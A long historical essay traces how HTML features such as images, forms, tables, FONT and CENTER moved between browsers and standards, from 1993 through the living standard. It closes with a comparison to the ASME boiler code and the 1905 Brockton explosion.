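HTML did not reach the standards track until two years and seven months after Andreessen's proposal. If Mosaic had waited until then to add images, as Berners-Lee had preferred, Midas or some other browser would almost certainly have shipped its own version, and writers might have had to choose between ICON and IMG. Andreessen was right to argue for early agreement on one tag. Jim Davis, a Cornell researcher who took part in the thread, had told the list that he did not care about the syntax so long as there was a standard,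 which was the right attitude toward the tag's name.

It served readers without images less well. For a while, the editors tried to improve this. The November 1994 draft defined a minimum level of HTML, called Level 0, so that writers could be confident their pages would work everywhere. It made alternative text mandatory for documents at that level, although its own grammar still treated ALT as optional. RFC 1866 dropped both Level 0 and the requirement. It says that browsers "may" use the ALT text, which by its definition means that a browser conforms whether or not it does so. Writers did not have to supply any, and the RFC's examples of image maps have no ALT text.

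One of its other examples is a revised version of the warning triangle from 1993:

`<IMG SRC="triangle.xbm" ALT="Warning:"> Be sure to read these instructions.`

The word "Warning" has moved inside the tag. If a browser ignored ALT, as it was allowed to, its users would get the instruction without the warning.

The editors could add ALT to the specification because browser makers had already added it to their browsers. Many writers did not use it, however, so requiring it would have made many existing pages invalid, which would have been awkward for a specification meant to describe common use.

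Market pressure was unlikely to correct the problem either. A writer who checked a page in Mosaic saw the picture and had no reason to suspect a problem. People on text terminals lost out, as did blind readers whose software reads the words aloud. Some of them complained, but they were a minority, and most writers never heard from them. In 1997 a contributor to a W3C accessibility list wrote that the HTML specification had always included too little about ALT. Dave Raggett, who was working on the next version, replied that he was struggling to bring the text up to the expected level.

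Limiting IMG to images also caused problems for programmers. SuikaWiki's *Compound Documents in HTML* preserves an Internet-Draft that proposed a general EMBED tag after HTML 2.0, much as Berners-Lee had done in 1993. The draft described IMG as arguably the most influential tag in the web's growth after the link, but blamed its "arbitrary restriction to image media" for the spread of separate extensions for each medium and browser. The draft's other main complaint was that IMG could not enclose anything, so its alternative text could not contain a link or a heading.

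These faults were foreseeable. Johnson had described working fallback text within hours of the proposal, and Weber had predicted the separate tags a day after it. The editors of HTML 2.0 inherited a design that one team had chosen under pressure to release its browser, and by 1995 they could do little more than describe it and recommend care. IMG fits the common account of HTML, in which the browser came first and the standard followed, but other parts of HTML 2.0 had a different origin. In their acknowledgments, Berners-Lee and Connolly credited Mosaic with introducing images but traced the material on forms to HTML+, a specification Raggett had drafted.

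## Forms and tables, where the draft came before the browsers

Dave Raggett, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, included tables and fill-in forms in his HTML+ draft of November 1993. Almost every browser that displayed tables did so after the draft came out. Mosaic had forms by November 1993, but its programmers had built them from earlier versions of HTML+. The common account that the draft proposed to standardise features browsers already had, much as HTML 2.0 later took in Mosaic's images, is therefore largely wrong about tables and only partly right about forms.

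The misunderstanding may come from the draft's abstract. In *HTML+ (Hypertext markup format)*, Raggett (1993) wrote that "Browser writers are experimenting with extensions to HTML" and that it was time to draw these ideas together. His next sentence lists tables, captioned figures and forms among the additions, so a reader could easily assume that browser writers had been experimenting with all three.

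Raggett meant HTML+ to be a superset of HTML that browsers could adopt gradually. It also had footnotes, equations and a replacement for IMG called IMAGE, which enclosed its own fallback text:

`<image src="tbl.gif">A photo of Tim Berners-Lee</image>`

This would have fixed the main fault in IMG, but by the following spring Raggett was using IMG and ALT for small pictures, and only a separate tag for larger figures still enclosed a description.

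### Designing tables from print

When tables came up on www-talk in March 1993, Berners-Lee called them "a can of worms" and wrote that they were "definitely not in HTML". Andreessen suggested copying the table commands of LaTeX, a typesetting system popular with scientists. Two days later Raggett posted a scheme of his own, after looking at LaTeX, Microsoft Word and a Unix program called tbl. A string of letters set the layout of each row:

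`<row cols="|cb||c|cb|">`

Here "c" centred the text, "b" put it at the bottom of the row, and the bars drew vertical lines.

Addison Wesley Longman's history adds that Raggett looked through magazines and newspapers to anticipate what people would want when publishing the same information online. He therefore drew on a great deal of existing practice, but from print and word processing rather than browsers.

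By the summer HTML+ included a model for tables, and browser developers discussed it at a workshop in July. *Re Tables* (Allen, 1993) reported that no one there had liked it, because a browser would have to go through each table twice, once to measure it and once to draw it. Some suggested that writers could use PRE, the tag for preformatted text, for the time being and line up their columns with spaces.

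Raggett had changed the markup considerably by November. Under the new draft, a library could set out its opening hours like this:

```
<table border>
<caption>Opening hours</caption>
<th>Weekday <th>Opens <th>Closes <tr>
<td>Monday <td>9.00 <td>17.00 <tr>
<td>Saturday <td>10.00 <td>13.00
</table>
```

TH marks a heading cell, TD marks a data cell, and TR separates one row from the next. With BORDER, the browser should draw lines around the cells. A writer can also merge cells. For example, `<th colspan=2>` stretches a heading across two columns.

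### How a browser should measure a table

The draft advised browser writers to choose column widths by reading through the table once and finding a minimum and a maximum width for every cell. In a message on 3 November, Raggett explained that the minimum is the length of the longest word, since text can wrap between words, and the maximum is the length of the whole text on one line. A column's minimum is the largest minimum among its cells, and its maximum is the largest maximum.

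Here is the calculation for a column of comments from the table that Raggett had used as an example in March, measured in characters:

| Text in the cell | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 8 | 8 |
| Bad year for farmers in the west. | 7 | 33 |
| Light trading due to a heavy winter. | 7 | 36 |
| Whole column | 8 | 36 |

Suppose the only other column holds years, which need 4 characters each. Ignoring borders and gaps, the table needs at least 12 characters and can use up to 40. In a window 60 characters wide, every cell fits on one line. In a window 24 characters wide, the years take 4 and the comments get the other 20, so each comment wraps onto a second line. The browser then draws each cell as ordinary text with its own margins. If it stores the minimum and maximum width of each column, it can adjust the table to a resized window without measuring everything again.

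Programmers whose browsers already displayed tables would hardly have needed this advice. One of the draft's examples also suggests that Raggett had no such browser. In the picture of the finished table, one cell contains the word "height" where the markup has 1.9. A browser would have shown the number, so he presumably made the picture by hand.

### Which browsers had tables in 1993

At least one browser had tables before the November draft. In *Status of Tables in HTML+?*, Perry (1993) mentioned in September that his browser for the Emacs text editor had "rudimentary table support". He was asking what had happened to the HTML+ proposal since the workshop, so he may well have based his table support on that proposal. He was not keen to go further. When the November draft appeared, Perry wrote that preformatted text would work just as well in 99 cases out of 100. He had first thought that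 HTML+ would be great to write in, and then that it would be "a pain to implement".

The better-known browsers did not support tables yet. Raggett wrote on 3 November that he still had to revamp his own browser to handle them. A week later Andreessen (1993), in *NCSA Mosaic for X 2.0 available*, announced a long list of new features that did not include tables.

Andreessen did not oppose tables, but he had told the list on 2 November that their being common did not by itself justify the complexity they introduced. This nearly reversed the February argument over IMG, when he had a working feature and other people wanted a better design. Now Raggett had a design, and Andreessen doubted that it was worth the work.

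Writers wanted tables. Weber, who had argued for a general media tag in February, called them the most anticipated part of HTML+ after forms and offered to write the code for Mosaic if NCSA would accept it. A month later he reported that application developers were begging for tables, while browser developers cited them as the main example of what was impractical in HTML+. He proposed a simple BOX tag as a compromise. Raggett preferred "proper tables", which he considered quite easy to implement, and said he would release a browser that supported them in early spring.

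Pei Wei's Viola browser was the first to implement the draft's forms and tables. In *ViolaWWW beta release is available* (February 1994), Wei listed HTML+ tables and forms among the new features and warned that they did not yet fully comply with the specification, which was still changing.

### Forms and the negotiation with Mosaic

Forms also began as a written proposal. HTML pages could already accept a string of search words, but not several separate answers. In January 1993, a month before Andreessen proposed IMG, Connolly and Raggett were discussing an INPUT tag for querying databases. In *Re Re QueryForms and Input tag*, Raggett (1993) posted a formal definition that gave each field a name, a type and a width. By June, Tony Johnson had a preliminary version of forms in Midas and wanted examples to test it on. Raggett sent him the current HTML+ definitions.

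Implementing forms raised questions that the early proposals had not settled. In September Wei (1993), in *Submitting input-form data to server*, asked for a standard way to send a completed form to a server. His example was a pizza order, in which a customer could tick several toppings that all had the same field name. Andreessen saw two possibilities:

`toppings=olive|mushroom`

`toppings=olive&toppings=mushroom`

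Within hours, Andreessen (1993) reported in *Fill-out form support* that his team had implemented the second, which was similar to Wei's own approach. The November draft of HTML+ also joined names and values with "&", as web forms still do.

The two sides were still negotiating in October. Raggett saw no need for a separate field type for multi-line text, but Andreessen replied that separate names made the browser's code cleaner. Raggett also thought that tick boxes and buttons already covered lists of options. By November the draft had a separate tag for each, TEXTAREA for longer text and SELECT for menus. Raggett justified TEXTAREA on the grounds that SGML limited the length of an attribute, so long text would not fit inside an INPUT tag.

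Mosaic gained forms in version 2.0. The November 1993 announcement lists them as new, "As per the current HTML+ spec", and Andreessen's messages show his team still writing the code in September. Addison Wesley Longman's history puts forms in the first version, in April, which cannot be right. Some later lists give January 1994, probably because they follow the versions for other kinds of computer. Mosaic 2.0 ran under X Windows, a display system for Unix workstations. In a survey that Georgia Tech's Graphics, Visualization, and Usability Center ran in January 1994, one user asked for a Macintosh version with forms and pointed out that only people with X Windows could fill in the survey.

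Forms then spread quickly. Around May 1994, Raggett wrote in *A Review of the HTML+ Document Format* that most browsers supported simple forms, and he credited NCSA with the pioneering work. In July, Connolly (1994) passed along Paul Burchard's revised forms section for HTML 2.0. Burchard's section shares wording with the HTML+ draft, including the sentence beginning "There can be several forms in a single document".

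HTML 2.0 left out two kinds of form field that the November draft had defined, one for drawing with a pen and one for recording a spoken message. By the spring, Raggett was listing both as under consideration. The common account is therefore partly right about forms, since the IETF standardised the features that browsers already had, but the browsers had mostly got them from HTML+.

### Arena, Mosaic and Netscape

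Tables took much longer. In his 1994 review, Raggett described support for them as "thin on the ground". Viola had limited support, and NCSA was still working on tables for Mosaic.

Raggett was writing a browser called Arena, mainly to prove that the new features could work rather than to win users. Progress was slow because Hewlett-Packard doubted that the Internet would succeed and gave him no money for a team. According to Addison Wesley Longman's history, he ended up writing it at home, on a computer on the dining table beside his children's crayons and Lego. He showed Arena at the first World Wide Web conference in Geneva in May 1994. He and several colleagues later used it to demonstrate other features, including tables that resized with the window.

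He was also still revising the markup. In November 1993 TR had separated one row from the next, but by the spring it enclosed a row:

```
<tr><th>Weekday<th>Opens<th>Closes
<tr><td>Monday<td>9.00<td>17.00
```

He turned several other tags into containers at about the same time. This brought HTML closer to other SGML formats and let writers apply settings, such as alignment, to everything inside a tag. Very few browsers displayed tables, so the change to TR can't have broken many pages.

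In September 1994 Quin (1994), who worked for the software company SoftQuad, told a questioner that NCSA had an experimental version of tables but no supported browser had them yet. He recommended using preformatted text or a picture of the table instead. A test version of Mosaic with tables followed in December.

Netscape 1.1 made tables widely available in 1995. It followed the HTML+ model and added its own attributes, including one for border thickness. Cybercultural's *1994*, a history of web publishing, describes tables as experimental in late 1994 and practical for designers only from 1995.

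### The CALS dispute and RFC 1942

By then there was a rival table model from CALS, a US Defense Department programme that specified document formats for defence contracts. Organisations such as the Navy used CALS tables in complex documentation. Raggett had included his own tables in HTML 3.0, a much larger draft that he published in March 1995. At an IETF meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, that spring, a group of SGML specialists protested that his tables contradicted the CALS model.

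The protesters reasonably wanted the standard to follow existing practice, but their practice came from technical manuals, while Netscape's users were filling the web with a different kind of table.

Raggett negotiated a compromise. *HTML Tables* (Raggett, July 1995) proposed a revised model that remained compatible with HTML+ and Netscape 1.1 but took in some features of CALS. One of these, as his January 1996 draft explains, was a way to group rows into a head, a body and a foot. A program can then identify the heading rows and keep them in view while the reader scrolls, or repeat them when a long table runs over several printed pages.

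The IETF published the result, *HTML Tables* (Raggett, 1996), as RFC 1942 in May 1996. Raggett made compatibility with the "widely deployed" Netscape version a major goal and easier import of CALS tables a subsidiary one. He also made it possible to display a large table while its data was still arriving, which partly met the workshop's 1993 objection. The RFC was Experimental, a category outside the standards track, so tables still had no formal standard even though many web pages already used them.

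W3C included tables in HTML 3.2 in January 1997. Netscape had already implemented them, working from a design that Raggett had published and then revised after several programmers tried it out. The standard looks like a record of what Netscape had done only if you ignore everything before the preceding two years.

The interval between the first proposal and wide use was probably the most valuable part. For about two years Raggett could replace his original scheme, rename tags and change the meaning of TR, because hardly any pages depended on them. For IMG, less than two months passed between Andreessen's proposal and Mosaic 1.0. Once Netscape 1.1 was in wide use, Raggett could still add to the table model but no longer change its basic design. Because of the delay, writers who needed tables in 1993 and 1994 had to line up columns by hand or use pictures.

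A written proposal and a trial browser also did not guarantee success. Raggett's markup for equations borrowed from LaTeX, as his first ideas for tables had. By the spring of 1994 CERN had an experimental browser that could display it, but HTML 3.2 left equations out.

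## HTML 3.0, HTML 3.2 and the features that could not be removed

Tables were one part of HTML 3.0, which Raggett published in March 1995 as a design for the next version of the whole language. The draft lapsed within about six months. In January 1997, W3C replaced it with HTML 3.2, which mostly recorded what the leading browsers already did. HTML 3.2 succeeded, but it made official several features that W3C hoped to get rid of, and browsers still support most of them.

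### A draft too large to approve

The IETF's notice for Raggett's *HyperText Markup Language Specification Version 3.0* (1995) lists 190 pages, although Addison Wesley Longman's later history gives 150. The draft covered tables, equations, footnotes, tab stops, a fixed banner for company logos, and text that flowed around pictures.

W3C's *Introduction to HTML 3.0* lists keeping a page's content separate from its appearance as one of HTML 3.0's design guidelines. Writers would mark a line as a heading, and a separate style sheet would set the size and colour of every heading. Readers could add their own preferences, such as larger type or colours they could tell apart. A new picture tag, FIG, could hold a full description with working links, which IMG could not.

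Raggett paid attention to existing practice. W3C called the web "a huge exercise in user testing" and had learned from the ways people abused HTML to get a particular effect. But Raggett responded by designing new features rather than approving the abuse.

The plan for switching to HTML 3.0 had a serious weakness. W3C recommended that servers send the new pages with a new label, so that older browsers would not garble them. In tests, those browsers offered to save the file to disk instead of displaying it. A writer who followed this advice would have needed a second copy of every page in HTML 2.0, although W3C expected programs to make the copies automatically. Netscape's private tags did not require a second copy, because other browsers ignored them.

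The IETF could not agree on such a long document. Its working group was open to anyone, and one member came back from three days away to more than 2,000 messages. Meanwhile, each browser maker implemented the parts of the draft it liked and announced that it supported HTML 3. Some advertised extensions to HTML 3, although no finished standard existed. The draft expired in September 1995, according to Wilson's *HTML 3.0*.

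W3C's *Introducing HTML 3.2* attributes the failure of HTML 3.0 to the size of the jump from HTML 2.0, which made the proposal "unwieldy". *HTML History*, a slide from the British library-technology group UKOLN, adds that there was little implementation experience. Arena and a few other experimental browsers had tried the features, but most people never used those browsers. Both explanations are plausible. But several of the draft's features later succeeded separately, and Wilson lists tables, text flow around images and the alignment of blocks of text. The draft's failure is therefore not a clear case against designing ahead of practice. Raggett might have done better to submit the features one at a time.

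### HTML 3.2 and the browser makers

In November 1995 Raggett invited the browser companies to a small meeting near Chicago. Eight people came, from Netscape, Microsoft, Spyglass, Sun, Pathfinder and W3C, and they made decisions quickly. In February 1996 W3C turned the group into a permanent board, with members from IBM, Microsoft, Netscape, Novell, SoftQuad and W3C. The board worked mostly by telephone and e-mail.

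Some decisions about HTML 3.2 were bargains. Netscape had invented BLINK, which made text flash, and Microsoft had invented MARQUEE, which made text slide across the screen. Netscape would give up BLINK only if Microsoft gave up MARQUEE. Addison Wesley Longman reports that they struck the deal and "both tags disappeared". This was true of the standard but not of browsers. Firefox, the successor to Netscape's browser, displayed blinking text until 2013, and browsers still scroll MARQUEE text.

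*HTML 3.2 Reference Specification* (Raggett, 1997) aimed to capture "recommended practice as of early '96". It included tags for underlining, struck-out text and defined terms, all of which HTML 2.0 had left out. Some details were accidents of earlier software. List bullets could be discs, squares or circles because Mosaic had drawn those shapes in 1993, and the sixteen named colours came from the standard Windows palette.

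HTML 3.2 was mainly a record of what browsers already did, but the board did not approve every browser feature. For example, some browsers let writers choose a typeface with the FACE attribute, but Raggett recorded that it was not part of HTML 3.2. He also planned ahead by reserving the STYLE tag for the style sheets that W3C was still developing.

A board of six organisations could reach agreement where an open mailing list could not, but it represented a narrower range of people. Every member except W3C was a software company, so writers and disabled readers depended on these companies, or on W3C's staff, to raise their concerns.

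### Appearance fixed into the page

FONT shows what the board accepted. A writer who wanted a large red heading could type:

`<FONT SIZE="+2" COLOR="red">Opening hours</FONT>`

The result looks like a heading on the screen, but nothing in the markup identifies it as one. A program that reads pages aloud cannot announce it as a heading or skip to it. With a heading tag and a style sheet, the same effect takes two lines, and the second can serve every page on the site:

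```
<H2>Opening hours</H2>
H2 { color: red; font-size: 150% }
```

Making the headings green on a 500-page site takes one change with a style sheet and at least 500 with FONT. In a draft of its accessibility guidelines, W3C (1999) said that replacing FONT with style sheets would also help people with low vision and often shorten downloads.

W3C knew about these problems when it approved the FONT tag. Raggett warned in the specification that later versions of HTML might phase it out. But style sheets were new and browsers barely supported them, so a standard without FONT would have conflicted with how most of the commercial web was written.

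Writers also misused tags that did have a meaning. W3C complained that they used heading tags to change the size of ordinary text, and invisible pictures to push words into position. These tags were older than HTML 3.2, so it did not cause the misuse, but it offered no working alternative.

### Tables as page layout

Tables turned out to be the most useful tool for appearance. Johansson, a Swedish web developer, describes the discovery that a table with its borders set to zero became an invisible grid for arranging a page. A museum could put two notices side by side like this:

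```
<table border=0><tr>
<td>The museum is closed on Mondays.
<td>Tickets cost five pounds.
</table>
```

In narrow columns, the browser would show:

```
The museum is        Tickets cost
closed on Mondays.   five pounds.
```

A sighted reader sees two notices. Some older screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud, read straight across the screen and produced "The museum is tickets cost closed on Mondays five pounds". Later programs read the markup one cell at a time, which works for this example. But many pages had tables inside other tables, and reading their cells in markup order could make little sense.

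W3C's *Tables*, a chapter of HTML 4.01, notes that a layout table with graphics could also force people with small screens to scroll sideways if it was designed on a large display.

In HTML 3.2, Raggett allowed tables "for layout purposes", although he warned that this typically caused problems for speech and text-only browsers. In a 2007 mailing-list discussion, *tables in html*, a contributor quoted this permission as evidence that layout had always been an intended use.

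By 1999, people used the TABLE tag for layout more often than for data, according to *Review by Harvey Bingham*. W3C had reversed its advice by then. Its *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 1.0* (Chisholm, Vanderheiden and Jacobs, 1999) told writers to avoid layout tables unless the contents made sense when read in order.

However, style sheets did not work well enough to replace layout tables. Web Style Guide, a manual for designers, called layout tables the biggest page-design barrier for disabled users. Yet its *Page layout* chapter recommended them for sites with a diverse audience, because Netscape and Microsoft had implemented style-sheet positioning inconsistently. When somebody asked in July 2000 why a W3C page used a layout table, Jacobs replied that the staff had tried style sheets without "enough success across browsers". On another list, a developer, rudy (2001), explained in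 *HTML Tables for layout rather than strictly for data presentaion* that people used tables "because they work, and the alternatives don't".

### What deprecation could do

W3C published HTML 4.0 in December 1997, eleven months after HTML 3.2. It deprecated FONT, CENTER and the tags for underlined and struck-out text, along with almost every attribute that controlled appearance. W3C's *Definitions and Conventions*, in a draft from that September, defines a deprecated feature as one that newer constructs have outdated. Writers should avoid it where practical, but browsers should keep supporting it. A later version of HTML might declare the feature obsolete, and browsers would then no longer have to guarantee support.

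HTML 4.0 came in a strict form without the deprecated features and a transitional form that allowed them. W3C also made alternative text compulsory for images, which the editors of HTML 2.0 had not managed to do. But browsers still displayed images without it as before.

Deprecation thus put pressure on page writers and almost none on browser makers. In 2009 van Kesteren, who worked on standards at the browser company Opera, recalled that browsers eventually had to implement the deprecated features. Another participant thought browser makers did this because of the market rather than to follow the standard. Both were probably reasons, since W3C had asked browser makers to do what their customers would have demanded anyway.

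### Lock-in and its critics

The CENTER tag is a simple example of how an installed base keeps a feature alive. HTML 3.2 offered two ways to centre a line:

```
<CENTER>Opening hours</CENTER>
<DIV ALIGN=CENTER>Opening hours</DIV>
```

DIV was more general than CENTER because it could also align text to the left or right. But Netscape had introduced CENTER before it supported DIV, and Raggett kept CENTER in the standard "on account of its widespread deployment".

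Suppose that a browser has a million users who each open 50 pages a day, and that one page in ten uses the CENTER tag. If the browser's maker drops the tag, users will see misplaced text on five million pages a day. The same pages will look right in a competitor's browser, so users will blame the maker and some will switch. Dropping the tag would shorten the browser's code by only a few lines. Every browser maker faces the same choice and keeps the tag. Because CENTER then works everywhere, writers have no reason to stop using it, and more pages come to depend on it. Even if most writers stopped, many old pages would have no one left to correct them.

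Economists call this lock-in. In 1985 Paul David argued that typists and employers were stuck with QWERTY, an inferior keyboard layout, because each had invested in the other's choice. W. Brian Arthur described the mechanism mathematically in 1989. In a simple version, a new user's benefit from a technology is *a* + *rn*, where *a* is its merit, *n* is the number of people who already use it and *r* is the extra benefit from each of them. Suppose DIV has a merit of 5 and CENTER a merit of 3, and every thousand existing pages add 1. If 4,000 pages use CENTER before DIV is available, the next writer gets 7 from CENTER and 5 from DIV, so that writer sensibly chooses CENTER, which widens the gap for later writers.

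Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the history and its significance. In their 1990 article *The Fable of the Keys*, they found that the best-known evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard, a wartime US Navy study, was poorly designed and that August Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. They later argued that an outcome is a market failure only if people could have known of a better one and switching to it would have been worthwhile. They expected such cases to be rare, because anyone who owns a clearly better technology can profit by persuading people to switch, for example by subsidising the first users.

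Their test is useful for HTML. Designers who used layout tables in 1997 chose reasonably, since style sheets did not yet work reliably. Most designers moved to style sheets when browsers improved, which suggests that the lock-in on new pages was temporary. But the argument about profit is weaker here. Much of the harm from layout tables fell on blind readers, who were too few to make accessible pages a decisive commercial advantage. Browser makers have also been locked in for much longer, because their browsers must still display the old pages.

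### XHTML 2 and the attempt to start again

After HTML 4, W3C tried to free the language from the constraints of existing pages and browsers. A workshop in May 1998 led to a new working group, which rebuilt HTML on XML, a stricter relative of SGML. A program that reads XML must stop at the first syntax error, whereas HTML browsers had always guessed what a careless writer meant. XHTML 1.0, published in 2000, kept nearly all of HTML 4's features but applied XML's syntax rules to them.

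XHTML 2 went further and gave up compatibility. Its designers fixed some of HTML's oldest faults. For example, an image could at last enclose its own fallback text:

`<img src="map.png">We are opposite the <em>station</em>.</img>`

XHTML 2 let IMG enclose a sentence to be shown in place of the picture, which was close to what Johnson and Berners-Lee had wanted in 1993. But existing browsers expected IMG to enclose nothing, so they would have shown both the picture and the sentence. Writers would have had to learn a new language that most readers' browsers could not display properly, and browser makers would have had to support it alongside the old one. Neither group had much reason to go first. W3C stopped work on XHTML 2 in 2009 without finishing it.

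XHTML 2 is better evidence against a clean break than HTML 3.0 is. Its designers had years to work and knew HTML's faults well, but they still could not offer any one writer or browser maker enough benefit to justify switching.

### Paving the cowpaths

Apple, Mozilla and Opera had already taken a different approach in 2004, when they founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to extend HTML without breaking existing pages. W3C later adopted their work as the basis of HTML5. van Kesteren and Stachowiak (2007) set out the approach in *HTML Design Principles*. Under the heading "Pave the Cowpaths", they advised the group to consider adopting a practice already widespread among writers rather than forbidding it or inventing a replacement. Their example was `<br/>`, the XML spelling of the tag for a line break. Many writers used it in ordinary HTML pages and it did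 no harm, so HTML5 would allow it.

Several people objected that a common practice could also be a bad one. Carlson, who argued for accessibility in the working group's discussions, wrote that the principle seemed to condone much that earlier specifications had discouraged, and asked the group to leave it out. A defender replied in *Rewording the Design Principles* that critics took it too literally. The defender said the group should study what writers were trying to do and how, then design features to suit, as a park might lay a path where people already walk across the grass.

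The two readings give opposite results for layout tables. On the literal reading, HTML5 should have approved them because millions of pages used them. On the other reading, their popularity showed that writers needed a proper way to lay out a page. The standard's editors rejected the literal reading. According to DAISY, a consortium that promotes accessible publishing, W3C's version of HTML5 only recommended against layout tables, while WHATWG's version prohibited them, which is now the rule.

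The principle also had limits. In a conflict, van Kesteren and Stachowiak put users ahead of people who wrote web pages, followed by browser makers and then the people who wrote the specification. They treated access for disabled people as essential. A group applying this ranking in 1993 would have had strong grounds to demand fallback text for images.

Their most useful idea was to write two sets of rules. One covers what writers may put in a new page, and the other, much larger set covers what browsers must be able to handle. Consider this common mistake, in which the bold and italic tags overlap:

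`<b>closed <i>on</b> Mondays</i>`

Raggett called overlapping tags an error in HTML 3.2. HTML 4 left the handling of errors undefined, so a company building a new browser had to work out what the popular ones did and copy it. HTML5 still forbids writers to overlap tags, but it codifies existing browser practice by specifying exactly how to display the result.

Some people found the arrangement odd. Schiller pointed out in 2007 that a page could be invalid HTML5 because it used an old tag that every valid browser had to support. He accepted the reason, that somebody in 2096 should be able to read a page from 1996, but suggested splitting the specification in two.

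### A standard without versions

In 2011 WHATWG stopped numbering versions of HTML. It now maintains a "living standard", a single text that its editors revise continually. W3C published competing versions for several years and gave up in 2019. The browser makers can add a feature when it is ready and correct a mistake within days, so nobody has to choose when to standardise the whole language. This works partly because only a few companies make the main browsers and most copies update automatically.

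Frequent revision has done much less to remove old features. WHATWG's *Obsolete features* chapter lists features that writers must no longer use, including FONT and CENTER, but browsers still have to display both. Layout tables also still cause problems. Meiert (2021) reports in *HTML Concepts* that the standard encourages browsers to guess which tables hold data and which only arrange the page.

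A few features have disappeared, including BLINK and Java applets, and in both cases browser makers acted first. BLINK was easy to drop because the words stay on the screen when they stop flashing. Applets were small programs embedded in a page with a tag that HTML 3.2 had made official. Browser makers stopped running them once they had become a security risk and few sites still needed them, and the editors later removed the tag from the standard.

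A standard that changes every week is also hard to write into law. American federal regulations can incorporate only a particular edition of a standard, so an agency must amend its rule to adopt a later one. The web's engineers could revise HTML constantly because no regulator had to approve each change.

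## Boiler codes and bank risk models, where industry practice became a safety rule

Most of HTML's faults were visible on the screen and did little harm, except to readers who could not see the screen. A boiler or a bank can fail with little warning and harm people who had no part in running it. In both industries, experts built a safety rule on methods that companies already used. American engineers did this for steam boilers in 1914, and banking supervisors did it for trading losses in 1996. The boiler code is still in use after many revisions. The supervisors had to fix the banking rule in 2009, because trading losses in the financial crisis had far exceeded the capital it required.

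### The boiler that passed inspection

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) first met in 1880, and more than 2,000 American boilers exploded over the next ten years. About 100,000 were in service by 1890, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year. Owners also raised the typical pressure from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Hartford, a company that insured and inspected boilers, counted 259 deaths from explosions in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881).

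On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and the ruins caught fire, killing 58 people. A Hartford inspector had examined the boiler the previous December and found no defects. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in Hartford's own journal, The Locomotive, attributed the explosion to a hidden crack in a lap joint.

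A boilermaker formed the shell by rolling a flat plate into a cylinder and riveting its edges together. In a lap joint one edge overlaps the other, so the shell is not quite round at that point. Steam pressure pushes the shell towards a true circle and bends the plate slightly each time the boiler heats up. A crack can then start on the inner face, where the overlapping edges touch, and go most of the way through the metal before anything leaks.

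At the inquest, five boiler experts agreed that no known test could find such a crack. Hartford had an interest in this conclusion because it had approved the boiler, but two of the five were state inspectors. (Some later accounts blame overheating, but the boiler had a plug designed to melt if the water ran low, and investigators found it intact.) The danger had been reported by 1897, when American Machinist described a crack in the lap joint of a working boiler that people had believed to be sound.

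The lap joint was common practice, so a code that only recorded common practice would have approved it. But some boilermakers already used a safer design, the butt joint, in which the edges of the plate meet with a strap riveted over them on each side. This keeps the shell round, so the plate bends much less.

### From Massachusetts to a national code

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and set up a Board of Boiler Rules after the Brockton explosion and a second explosion at a shoe factory in Lynn. Ohio followed in 1911. That year ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a uniform code. Meier also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. The chairman of the code committee, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME describes the work as a joint effort by manufacturers, users, government agencies and other interested groups.

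Some manufacturers objected to pressure limits, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules. John Parker, a Philadelphia boilermaking engineer, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The committee finished the first edition in 1914, and ASME published it in 1915, in 114 small pages. The code required butt joints along the length of larger boilers.

The code also turned the engineers' usual calculation of strength into a rule:

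`P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)`

P is the highest pressure allowed, S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the joint as a fraction of the strength of solid plate, and R is the radius of the shell. F is the factor of safety, which was 5 for new boilers. The Brockton boiler had a radius of 36 inches and plates three-eighths of an inch thick. If its steel could bear 55,000 psi and its joint was 70% as strong as solid plate, it should burst at about 400 psi, and the formula would allow 80 psi.

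An engineer could measure the plate and pull samples of steel apart to check their strength. The factor of 5 was a judgement, meant to cover wear, poor workmanship and whatever else the calculation missed. A crack most of the way through the plate might still use up the whole margin. Banning the lap joint from larger boilers removed a danger that the formula did not account for and inspectors could not detect.

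Old boilers stayed in use, as old tags did in HTML. Decades later, Farm Collector published a letter in which a museum curator warned owners of historical steam engines about these cracks.

ASME kept revising the code. Its committees issue Code Cases, which permit materials and methods that existing rules do not cover. New methods also came from tests. ETHW's *Fusion-Welded Test Boiler Drum* describes a drum that Combustion Engineering welded instead of riveting and tested in 1930. The test was the first in a series that led the industry to accept welding, which eliminated the overlapping plates. According to ASME, the 2001 edition had more than 16,000 pages, and over 800 volunteers work on the code at any one time.

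ASME could not enforce the code, so enforcement depended on state laws. These varied at first, and boiler makers had to satisfy each state separately. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 approval stamps. In 1919 the chief inspectors began to organise a National Board to coordinate their work. By the early 2000s, 49 states had adopted at least part of the code.

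A design rule can shut out a better design, but some states allowed exceptions. National Board Bulletin's *South Carolina Boiler Safety Act* (2005) reprints a law that lets an owner install a boiler of special design after showing that it is as safe as one that follows the regulations. The owner bears the burden of proof, but can at least test the boiler.

### Evidence on later accidents

Deaths have fallen greatly over the long run. Hartford counted 259 in 1880, while the National Board counted 14 in 2000 and 12 in 2001, according to Engineered Systems' *Boiler injuries increase in 2001*. The later figures include other pressure vessels as well as boilers, so boiler deaths fell by at least this much. Accident counts are harder to compare because the National Board's total of 2,219 incidents in 2001 includes failures that were not catastrophic.

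The code probably deserves a good part of the credit, but steel also improved, insurers kept inspecting, automatic controls replaced some of the work of attendants, and factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory article *Pressure vessel safety* credits codes and standards for the reliability of pressure vessels, but there is no comparison group of modern boilers without a code.

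Engineered Systems also reports that human error played a part in 86% of the incidents in 2001. The National Board counts faulty design and fabrication as human error, so the figure doesn't show whether the code had solved the problem of design.

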